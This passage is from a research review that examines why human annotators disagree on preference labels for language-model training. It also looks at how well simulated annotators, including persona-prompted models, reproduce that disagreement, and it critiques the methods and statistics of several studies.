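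Carelessness does not explain these changes well. Answers varied more when the comparison involved more trade-offs, and people who took longer to answer were less consistent. An earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found 96.1% stability over all repeated comparisons in its first experiment and 97.6% among answers that took at least nine seconds. Keswani and colleagues also found that some people gradually based their choices on fewer facts about the patients, while others fluctuated without a clear direction.

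People can also have good reasons for changing their answers. In *DRACULA* (2026), users chose which steps an AI research assistant should take when writing a report. One user first asked for a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience, then dropped it when thinking of themselves as the reader. Individual users scored between 0.434 and 0.945 on a scale where 1 means identical selections.

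Some of these changes may also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift an annotator's judgements in one direction during a session. If many annotators work under the same conditions, they could make similar errors that look like a shared preference.

General principles seem steadier than individual choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 former PRISM participants the description of how an AI should behave that they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% said it still represented their preferences. But agreeing with something you once wrote is easier than making the same choice again without seeing the first one.

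### Answers without a preference behind them

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels do not record a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions correlated poorly over time. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

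Ghafouri and colleagues describe a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, which stay the same over time and across wordings. Constructed preferences lie between the two. People form them on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so their answers can change when the question draws attention to something else. A fourth category, measurement artefacts, covers answers from people who misread the response or misunderstood the task.

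They propose four tests to tell these apart:

- Ask the same question later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the question without changing its meaning. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the responses. Different answers suggest that the annotator is putting in little effort.
- Ask several questions about the same value. Answers that do not fit together suggest that the annotator has no settled position.

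None of the tests detects annotators who consistently interpret the instructions differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can pass every test and still disagree. The psychiatrist who gave low scores to responses that did not say they came from an AI would probably pass too.

Few preference datasets repeat questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where someone had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

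The cases show that some ratings are nearly meaningless, but not how many. The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, and they decided which were non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Such prompts may matter little in practice, because ratings of greetings like "Hi there!" give a model little information about people's values.

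Their broader estimate for PRISM is less convincing. They report that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, but many of these pairs seem to contain different responses. PRISM asked annotators to distinguish between responses, so different scores for them need not be inconsistent. Of the 136 conflicting pairs in one count, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. A robustness check also seems to have included pairs of different responses, since it used about 44,000 pairs, close to the 48,000 produced by pairing up four answers to the opening message of each PRISM conversation.

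In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made roughly the same request in different words, and people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average ratings for those two prompts were also far apart, at 80 and 65. Annotators may have seen a real difference in meaning, since only one version mentions ignoring alarms.

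### Would filtering remove sincere minorities?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

They measure each annotator's consistency by dividing the variation in that person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation expected at random. They then split the PluriHarms annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

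The study counted flipped labels by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% matches the sum of these two counts if the dataset has about 150 prompts, in which case keeping only the more consistent half flips about 11% of labels. Some close votes would change with any smaller group of annotators, and the study does not compare its result with a random split.

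The larger problem is that the measure doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy. The first rates all five at 90. The second gives 90 to the two that could help a stalker and 10 to the three that ask about public records. If both people use the whole scale elsewhere, only the first looks consistent, even if each would repeat their ratings exactly a month later.

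Filtering could therefore remove sincere minorities, especially people who consider most requests harmless and a few dangerous. That rating pattern might also explain why less consistent annotators were more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. It could equally arise if strict people tend to rate everything in a sensitive theme near the top of the scale.

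Filtering annotators by inconsistency is less likely to target a particular demographic group, because age, gender, politics and personality explained very little of the inconsistency among 97 annotators. The data cannot rule out small effects, however. Inconsistency is also a poor basis for deciding whom to exclude, since the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the measure in the same analysis, and the annotator for only about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

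Repeating questions is a safer way to identify careless annotators. The recommended minimum is 15–20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items between repeats so that people don't remember their answers. Even with 20 repeats, someone who is truly 70% consistent could score anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the test can reliably identify only the most erratic annotators.

Another option is to ask people to review their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label, and later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. A label that an annotator later rejects was probably a mistake, while one they still defend when nobody else chose it is more likely a sincere minority view. The reviews showed that mistakes were often mixed in with legitimate differences, and a majority vote would discard both.

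### Stable habits behind unstable choices

The same data show that annotators can be recognisable even when they contradict themselves. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* trained a program to guess which of the four annotators had written a given label and explanation. The program was right 57.3% of the time when given one annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time when given an average of 50 annotations from the same person.

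The researchers trained and tested the program on different sentence pairs, so it could not succeed by memorising items. Because annotators who discuss the same sentences tend to write similar things, they also removed some of the information about each sentence pair before the comparison. Separately, they shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times and found that chance could not explain the differences in writing style.

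This is good evidence that annotators have consistent habits, but some of these are habits of writing, which may not reflect distinctive preferences. For example, one annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used words such as "might" and "I" most often. The result also does not show that habits last for months, because the program compared annotators across items, not over time.

An annotator's individual answers can be unreliable while their average taste is stable enough to learn, which helps reconcile the two sides of the evidence. If someone picks the shorter response 60% of the time across many similar pairs, with each choice independent of the others, they would make the same choice only 52% of the time when shown a pair twice, barely more often than chance. Over 400 pairs, though, they would pick the shorter response about 240 times, while someone with no such preference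 would rarely pick it more than 220 times.

Researchers who want to simulate particular people therefore need many labels from each of them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* also tested whether small language models could imitate the annotators. Prompting the models with up to 50 past examples gave limited and unstable results, and training them further on each annotator's past work was more effective.

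### When both responses are acceptable

Some disagreement may matter little to the people who disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each prompt. Instead of choosing a favourite, participants could accept any number of responses, including none. The final data cover 107 prompts, each with judgements from three people.

On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, and people accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. If annotators must choose one, the data will contain a winner even when they would accept both.

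The 79% is less striking given that people accepted 65% of all responses. If everyone accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-accepted responses, and people would accept more than one response 72% of the time. The results show that these annotators were lenient, but not that they agreed on which responses were acceptable.

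Picking a single winner can also make one response look like the favourite when there is none. Response A won 57 prompts and B won 36 when only the most accepted response per prompt counted, although B received slightly more acceptances in total. Responses tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule probably favoured A.

Annotators' indifference matters for a simulator because forced choices can make it look like disagreement. Four people who have no preference but must choose will be unanimous on only one pair in eight. A tie option can reveal their indifference. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared 209 pairs and could call the responses equally good. Their verdicts matched 70% of the time and were opposite only 4.5% of the time. In most of the other cases, one group saw a difference and the other did not. *Distill, Debate, Discover*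 (2026) found a similar pattern when people compared research ideas. Two human judges gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but contradicted each other just 10% of the time.

Indifference does not explain all disagreement. Annotators in MultiPref could also call a tie, yet on 39% of pairs some of the four annotators chose opposite responses. If each annotator independently picked the less popular response at a constant rate, any given two would choose opposite responses on about 20% of pairs, well above the 4.5% between the two groups. Some of this disagreement may therefore reflect the differences in taste that Zhang and colleagues describe.

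Someone may find two responses acceptable, such as two recipes, and still strongly prefer one. Chua and colleagues did not ask which accepted response people liked best, so their data cannot show how often a forced choice would have recorded a real preference.

### What a simulator should copy

Each explanation calls for a different kind of simulated annotator. If disagreement comes from stable preferences, each simulated annotator needs its own tastes, which should hold on new prompts and when the same pair is shown again. If it comes from constructed preferences, the annotator's choices should change with wording or context as people's do. If it comes from non-attitudes, the annotator should choose almost at random on prompts that people have no opinion about and more consistently on others. If people often find both responses good enough, the annotator should call ties as often as they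 do and choose at random only when it has to pick one.

All four can be true of the same person on different pairs. A simple model can represent this by calculating how strongly an annotator prefers A to B on one occasion:

d = s + c

Here, s is the annotator's lasting preference and c is a temporary shift caused by wording, mood or context. The annotator picks A if d is above a threshold t, picks B if d is below −t, and otherwise calls a tie. If there is no tie option, they choose at random when d is between −t and t. Stable disagreement comes from differences in s between people, while constructed preferences come from a large c. Non-attitudes appear when s and c are both close to zero. An annotator with a large t considers many pairs equally good.

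Repeating questions helps separate s from c, rewording them shows how much of c depends on phrasing, and offering a tie option helps estimate t. A simulator that only flips a fixed share of labels models both sincere minority views and indifference as mistakes.

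## Do simulated annotators disagree on the same items as people?

Annotators simulated by language models mostly disagree on different preference pairs than human annotators do. Measured correlations between the two kinds of disagreement are usually between 0.1 and 0.25. The match is better when annotators apply a written rule, for example to decide whether a speech is about taxes. The correlations are low partly because there are too few human labels, and two people's choices are weak evidence of whether a hundred people would be divided on a pair.

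### Pairs that divide people and pairs that divide models

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared simulated and human annotators directly. They took 720 preference pairs from Anthropic's public data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had 33 computer science students label them after an hour of training. Two students labelled each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined so that students could apply their own standards.

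Each student judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one format, they scored single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two responses on a scale from −2 (A much better) to +2 (B much better), with 0 for neither. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart, for example if one student found A much better (−2) and the other found B slightly better (+1). About 10% of items were ambiguous in the first format and 13% in the second.

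The two formats divided the students on mostly different items. The researchers calculated what share of each format's ambiguous items was also ambiguous in the other, then took the harmonic mean of the two shares, so 0 means no common items and 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.25, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance for sets of these sizes. The amount of disagreement on each item correlated at only 0.2 between the two formats.

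The simulated annotators were eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Dsouza and Kovatchev first labelled the pairs of responses using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, without asking the models anything. They counted the more predictable response as the preferred one. They then compared five pairs of models. Three paired a model with its own instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. The other two paired Llama with Mistral, once before and once after this tuning.

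The models agreed with each other far more than the students did. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for four of the five model pairs and 0.75 for the fifth, compared with 0.43 for the students' preferences. Disagreement between models correlated with disagreement between students at only about 0.1, and the overlap of ambiguous items was below 0.07 for every pair of models.

Prompting did no better. The researchers asked the four instruction-tuned models to score and compare responses and to say how difficult each item would be to judge, but found no correlation with the students' disagreement.

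These simulated annotators were weak because a model and its own fine-tuned version will often agree, and because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is rather than how good the answer is. Larger models' perplexity-based labels matched the students' labels more closely, so larger models might also be better at disagreeing on the same items as people.

### What two labels per pair can show

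Annotators who rarely disagree can get a low overlap score even when they disagree on the same pairs as people. Suppose two models strongly disagree on 2% of pairs and the students on 13%. Even if the students also strongly disagreed on all of the models' pairs, the overlap would be only 0.27, and chance would give 0.03. An overlap below 0.07 may therefore be partly due to how rarely the models disagreed.

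The correlation also has a ceiling. If people split 50/50 on half of all pairs and 90/10 on the rest, two random people would disagree on 50% of the first kind and 18% of the second. If a researcher asked two people about every pair and then asked two others, the disagreements in the two rounds would correlate at only 0.11, even though everyone comes from the same population. Predictions from someone who knew exactly which pairs were divisive would correlate with the disagreements in either round at only 0.34.

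A correlation of 0.1 therefore doesn't show that the models did worse than another pair of students would have. The study needed a second, independent pair of students to settle this. The correlation of 0.2 between formats can't settle it, because the same two people labelled each item both times, so any lasting difference in their tastes would affect both sets of labels.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the question format than on the item, but students answering inconsistently could produce the same result. A student's preferences matched across the two formats 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two different students in the preference format. No student answered the same item twice in the same format, so the data can't separate the effect of the format from students' ordinary inconsistency.

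### Asking a model to predict the split

A single model can also estimate how divided people would be. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this in 60 set-ups with models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They varied how the model reasoned and whether the prompt included five worked examples. They obtained predictions either by asking the model what percentage of annotators would choose a label or by asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers.

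The items came from three tasks: preferences in HelpSteer2, hate speech in posts from the social network Gab, and emotions in Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset. Ni and colleagues used only items with at least four human labels and scored the predictions with two measures.

If a share p of annotators chooses response A, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and at most 0.25, when they split evenly. VarCorr is the correlation, across items, between the variance of the human labels and the variance implied by the model's predictions. It measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. DistAlign is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better.

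An example with three preference pairs shows why both are necessary. The percentages are the share of people who choose response A.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | VarCorr | DistAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 100% | 80% | 50% | | |
| Model that is off by ten points each time | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Model that reverses every majority | 0% | 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
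| Model that always predicts 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined | 0.27 |

A model that reverses every majority has a perfect VarCorr, because an 80/20 split and a 20/80 split have the same variance. Its DistAlign is worse than that of a model that always predicts 50%, even though the second model's predictions don't distinguish divisive pairs from easy ones.

On random samples of 1,000 items per task, VarCorr was much lower for preferences than for hate speech. The table gives the best score from any prompted model and the scores of two small language models trained on human labels, ModernBERT and DeBERTa.

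| Task | Best prompted model | ModernBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.23 means that the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in how divided people were, compared with about 21% for hate speech. Four or five labels measure a split imprecisely, so even someone who knew the true split on every pair in the imaginary population above would reach a VarCorr of only 0.64 with five labels per pair. The best result on preferences is still well below that.

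Human labels helped the small models on the other tasks, but on HelpSteer2 the models learned almost nothing about which pairs divide people. This may be because a hateful post often contains clues, such as a slur, while disagreement about two long responses depends on tastes that the text doesn't reveal. The choice of pairs may also have made the task harder. Only 2,467 HelpSteer2 pairs had four or more labels. If the developers collected extra labels mainly where the first ones conflicted, most of these pairs were divisive, leaving less variation for a model to detect. The small models also had fewer training examples for HelpSteer2 (1,250) than for each of the other datasets (2,000).

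Larger models did predict disagreement better on preference data. The best VarCorr on HelpSteer2 was 0.13 for the 8-billion-parameter models and 0.23 for the largest. Including the five worked examples made predictions worse on this dataset.

Asking the model for a percentage gave a better VarCorr than counting ten sampled answers in 95% of matched comparisons. This is a reason for caution about simulated pools that consist of one model answering repeatedly, though the test was somewhat unfair to them because the prompt for the sampled answers asked which label the majority would choose. A model that answers this correctly should give the same label every time, however close the vote.

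### A constant guess on the most divided pairs

Ni and colleagues also tested the models on 200 items per task where people were closely split, meaning that at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the labels. On HelpSteer2, the small trained models had a DistAlign of 0.094 and 0.109. The best prompted model scored 0.170 or 0.180, depending on which of two tables in the paper is correct. One table apparently has the HelpSteer2 and hate speech columns swapped, and 0.170 fits the other results better.

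A program that ignores the text and always answers 50% would do about as well as the trained models and better than every prompted one. HelpSteer2 has at most five annotators per pair, and the only qualifying splits for pairs with four or five labels are 2–2 and 3–2. The constant guess is right on a 2–2 split and off by 0.10 on a 3–2 split. The researchers do not explain in the appendix how they handled 2–2 ties, which have no majority to disagree with. The constant guess has an error of exactly 0.10 if they left the ties out, and a lower error if they kept any.

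Ni and colleagues do not make this comparison, which follows arithmetically from their selection rule. They interpret the trained models' lead on these pairs as evidence that human labels are valuable, but we would expect a VarCorr near zero and an error near 0.10 from a model that has learned to predict roughly 50% for every pair. The prompted models had larger errors because they predicted a lopsided vote where the vote was close, or leaned towards the wrong response.

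A constant guess also beats every model on the other tasks. The selection rule keeps the constant guess within 0.167 of the true share on any item, and no model had an average error that low on hate speech. GoEmotions has at most five annotators per comment, so a constant guess again has an error of 0.10 or less, while the lowest error by any model on the three emotion tasks was 0.138.

### Do reasoning models miss disagreement?

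The study's main finding is that models trained to reason make worse predictions on items where people are split. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it with chat models of the same sizes. On the closely split items, the reasoning models won only 18% of the matched comparisons, and making them think longer rarely helped. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions 70% of the time, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem.

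To find out why, the researchers read 40 Gab posts on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's output focused on the annotation guideline, on the assumption that everyone would apply it the same way, while DeepSeek-V3's output discussed how people with different backgrounds might react. For posts that mocked "the left", for example, DeepSeek-R1 did not treat the left as a protected group, but DeepSeek-V3's output mentioned that people on the left might find such language offensive. DeepSeek-V3 predicted the more divided vote in 87.5% of the posts.

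This suggests that the reasoning models predict more lopsided votes. Such predictions always score worse on items selected for close votes, whether or not the model can tell which items are divisive. On the random samples, which include many items that people agree about, the reasoning models had the smaller average error in 62% of comparisons, and their VarCorr was not significantly different.

HelpSteer2 was an exception, because the reasoning models also did worse on its random sample. This gives the finding some support for preferences in particular. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

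### Better results when coders follow a written rule

The main evidence on the other side comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-coding tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a passage concerns fiscal policy or uses moral rhetoric. For each study, 13 language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied a written codebook to 100 texts. The three researchers coded the same texts using that codebook, without discussing difficult cases.

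The models disagreed about three times as often on texts that divided the human coders as on texts where the coders agreed. Nakamura and colleagues measured the models' disagreement with Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that answer yes. This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models give different answers. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the models' Gini impurity averaged 0.075 on texts where all three coders gave the same answer and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. A group of 165 people recruited online also disagreed more on texts that divided the coders.

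Some of the large difference between this result and the correlation of 0.1 in the student study comes from how each team measured disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues used 13 models, which averages out much of the randomness. If they had used only two of those models, chosen at random, the models' disagreement would have correlated with splits among the coders at only about 0.2. Even on the texts that divide people, two models agree about three quarters of the time.

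The result may not carry over to preferences, because a codebook gives everyone the same standard. Coders then disagree mainly when a text is borderline or the rule is unclear, and either can affect both people and models. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook for one task, Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders.

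Preferences have no such rule. People can each easily choose between the long and short necklace answers and still disagree, while models that share a bias towards length would agree. The political science result is more likely to apply to pairs that each annotator finds hard, such as two vague answers with different faults.

Text coding also includes many easy items. In four of the 14 studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so most passages were plainly not about the topic. People agree with each other on such passages, and so do models, which makes their patterns of disagreement look more alike. The match will be weaker in a preference dataset with fewer obvious cases, even if the simulated annotators are equally good.

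Labelling emotions is closer to judging preferences, since no rule settles whether a sarcastic comment sounds amused or annoyed. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, choosing from 28 possible labels. They measured the spread of labels with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly between two labels. Human and model entropy correlated at 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa, a small language model trained on human labels from the same dataset.

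Even the lower figures may be slightly too high. The researchers oversampled comments with full agreement and full disagreement, which are easier to tell apart and made up half of their sample but only a fifth of the original data. They also appear to have drawn the sample from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa may have been trained on some of the comments, which would raise its score.

How closely the models' answers tracked people's depended on the emotion. For gratitude, which people often express explicitly, the correlation across comments between the share of people and the share of model answers choosing the label was 0.59 to 0.76. For approval, which readers often have to infer from context, it was only 0.10 to 0.15.

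Each model labelled every comment ten times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, the entropy correlation was about 0.21 for all four models. For Qwen3-8B, this was up from 0.11 at the lowest temperature, but for GPT-5.4-mini, raising the temperature made no difference. More randomness therefore did not reliably shift the disagreement to the comments that people disagreed on. Inoshita and colleagues stress that variation across repeated samples reflects a single model's uncertainty, while disagreement among people also reflects differences in how they perceive emotions.

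### Newer models on preference pairs

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of recent models on preference pairs, with 21 models judging 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the models that made a clear choice picked the less popular response. Seven people then judged 21 pairs that had divided the models, and any two people agreed 57.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

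Disagreement among models can thus point to pairs that divide people. But Cao and colleagues selected the 21 pairs by hand and added only two control pairs, too few to show how much these people agree when models agree. Their design also cannot reveal pairs that divide people but not models. These pairs matter most when a simulated pool replaces people, because the pool would label them as easy.

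Cao and colleagues also looked at why the models disagreed. They asked each model to compare the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. In one example, 19 models compared two home workout plans. All of them found plan B more specific, and every model that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful, but they split 11–8 over which plan was better. Across all pairs, models that chose different winners agreed on 86% of the qualities. The seven people agreed on 93% of the qualities they compared in the 21 pairs.

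In both groups, much of the disagreement seems to come from judges weighting qualities differently. This resembles a difference in taste more than confusion over a rule, which is encouraging for pools made of different models. Seven people are too few to show whether people's weights vary as the models' do. Some of the models' disagreement was also about facts. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more accurate only 64% of the time.

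A model's confidence may also indicate which pairs are hard. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had GPT-6 Luna choose between two tutors' answers on behalf of a described student. Two of the researchers did the same task for 204 comparisons. The model agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. They were more likely to pick the answer the model preferred when the model was more confident.

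This is better than the older results, but the researchers were predicting what a described student would like, not choosing for themselves, and they worked from the same profile as the model. The difference between 74% and 70% could also be chance. A second model agreed with GPT-6 Luna on 81.4% of the comparisons, so the two models again agreed more often than the two people did.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that a model was better at judging which of two arguments was more persuasive when people agreed more on the answer, with a correlation of 0.30. Some correlation is unavoidable, because no answer can match most people on a pair that splits them evenly. The correlation does not show that the model could identify those pairs in advance.

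Adding models to a pool does not necessarily make it better at predicting human choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, combined eight models by majority vote. The vote predicted human choices less well than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

Some disagreement between simulated annotators is unrelated to the quality of the responses. *Whose Gold?* tested three open models from 2026 on samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs and showed each pair in both orders. The models reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of the pairs when the order changed. For one model, only 47% of the labels stayed the same when the required output format changed and the rest of the prompt did not. Varying the order or format would therefore add a lot of disagreement to a pool of simulated annotators, but not necessarily on the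 pairs that divide people.

In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts annotate each pair. All three models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. On pairs where the two majorities differed, one model sided with the crowdworkers 46% of the time, with the experts 34% of the time, and with neither in the remaining cases. A pool of such models could disagree on the same pairs as people do and still give too little weight to the experts' view.

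### Do people disagree more about close pairs?

The Boltzmann rule implies that simulated annotators disagree on the same items as people, but *Whose Gold?* found no such pattern in MultiPref. It sorted the pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses. The crowdworkers' majority differed from the experts' majority on 48% of the pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of those from the most widely separated ones. Annotators simulated with the Boltzmann rule would disagree less as the gap grew, if overall model quality were a good guide to the quality of each response.

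The test is rough because a weaker model sometimes writes the better response, only six models were used, and each group had two annotators, so a tie-breaking rule decided many of the majorities. A finer test would need a quality score for each response, but a score from a single reward model would assume one ranking for everyone, as the Boltzmann rule does.

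## Can personas reproduce which people disagree with which?

Persona-prompted annotators can match how divided a population is overall, but they split along group lines more sharply than people do. Two people of the same age, education and politics often disagree, while two simulated annotators with those traits tend to give the same answer. Much of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and labelling tasks such as spotting offensive posts, and less from preference pairs.

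### How to build a pool of personas

A researcher starts with a list of traits for each simulated annotator, taken from a census, a survey or the records of real annotators. A template turns each list into a description, such as "You are a 34-year-old nurse from Leeds who votes Labour". The researcher puts each description in front of every preference pair and collects the model's choices. With 100 personas and 500 pairs, this takes 50,000 model calls. The labels have the same form as real annotation data, so the researcher can check how often any two personas agree.

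That pattern can match people's only if two conditions hold. First, the traits must predict what people prefer. If nurses like the same responses as everyone else, including the occupation in a persona can't improve even a perfect model's predictions. Second, the model must link each trait to the right preference with the right strength. If older people tend to prefer formal answers, a model may miss the tendency, reverse it, or apply it to every older persona.

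### How much do people's traits explain?

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, tested the first condition on ten datasets in which several people had labelled the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They fitted a regression that predicts each label from the annotator's traits and gives each text its own baseline, since some texts are ruder than others. Together, the recorded traits explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance in the labels. Most of the datasets recorded only basic demographics such as age and gender, but three also covered attitudes.

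These figures are shares of all the variation, including differences between texts that every annotator notices. Disagreement is the variation that remains after removing those differences. For seven of the ten datasets, the last column of the table divides the traits' share by that remainder.

| Task | Differences between texts | Annotators' traits | Unexplained | Traits' share of the disagreement |
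|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability, mostly US annotators | 33.5% | 9.7% | 56.8% | 15% |
| Toxicity, posts from three websites | 24.3% | 10.6% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Social bias | 72.7% | 3.1% | 24.2% | 11% |
| Irony | 19.8% | 9.1% | 71.1% | 11% |
| Sentiment | 29.3% | 3.6% | 67.1% | 5% |
| Offensiveness | 29.0% | 2.9% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | 50.8% | 0.5% | 48.7% | 1% |

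By contrast, traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Personas can therefore perform very well in a study of voting but be of little use for labelling tweets.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from random slips, which no persona can predict. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

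The survey also shows that the effect of identity depends on the task. Gender, race and politics are linked to how people label hate speech and toxicity, but demographics do not consistently explain differences in judgements of sentiment or word similarity. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. A persona that describes someone's values may therefore work better than one that gives only their nationality.

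None of the ten datasets contains choices between two chatbot responses, and the regression would not suit such data well. It treats a trait as shifting a person's labels by the same amount on every text. If the order of responses is shuffled, people with a given trait would favour "response A" in general only if they tended to pick whichever came first. Otherwise, a trait such as age would matter only through the content of the responses, for example if older annotators preferred the more formal one. The regression has no term for this, so traits could explain more or less of the disagreement over preference pairs than the 1% to 15% in the table. Ali and colleagues' ratings of chatbot responses give some reason to expect a low figure, since people of the same gender or political leaning disagreed a great deal.

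### What a trait that explains 5% can predict

Suppose half of all annotators prefer response A in some pair, and half of the annotators are young and half old. With two equal groups and an even split overall, the share of variance that age explains is the square of the gap between the groups:

variance explained = (share of young people choosing A − share of old people choosing A)²

If age explains 5% of the variance, about 61% of young people and 39% of old people choose A, a gap of 22 percentage points. A perfect model would reproduce these percentages exactly. Its best guess for any individual would still be the option most of that person's age group chooses, which is right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

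| Variance explained by the trait | Share choosing A in each group | Best possible accuracy | Two people from the same group agree | Two people from different groups agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% and 39% | 61% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 15% | 69% and 31% | 69% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 72% | 92% and 8% | 92% | 86% | 14% |

At 5%, two people in the same age group are only five percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. Adding traits helps only if each one adds new information, and Hu and Collier's figures already cover all the recorded traits combined.

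The perfect model also has to turn its percentages into choices. If every persona picks its group's favourite, personas always agree with others of the same age and never with those of a different age. The overall agreement rate is still 50%, as it is among the real people.

Alternatively, each young persona could pick A with a probability of 61% and each old one with a probability of 39%. Agreement within and between the groups would be correct. But if shown the same pair again, a persona would give a different answer 47.5% of the time, as often as it disagrees with others in its group. Real annotators with stable tastes are more consistent. The pool would also have no equivalent of a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who agree on hundreds of pairs because they both dislike long answers, since nothing in the personas' descriptions would link them.

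### Do models give traits the right weight?

To test the second condition, Hu and Collier had language models predict individual annotators' labels on four of the datasets, with and without a description of the annotator. The descriptions helped only a little. For irony, where traits explain about 9% of the variance, adding descriptions increased the share explained by the six largest models' predictions by an average of one percentage point. GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall, but on three of the four tasks its predictions explained slightly less of the variance when it was given the descriptions.

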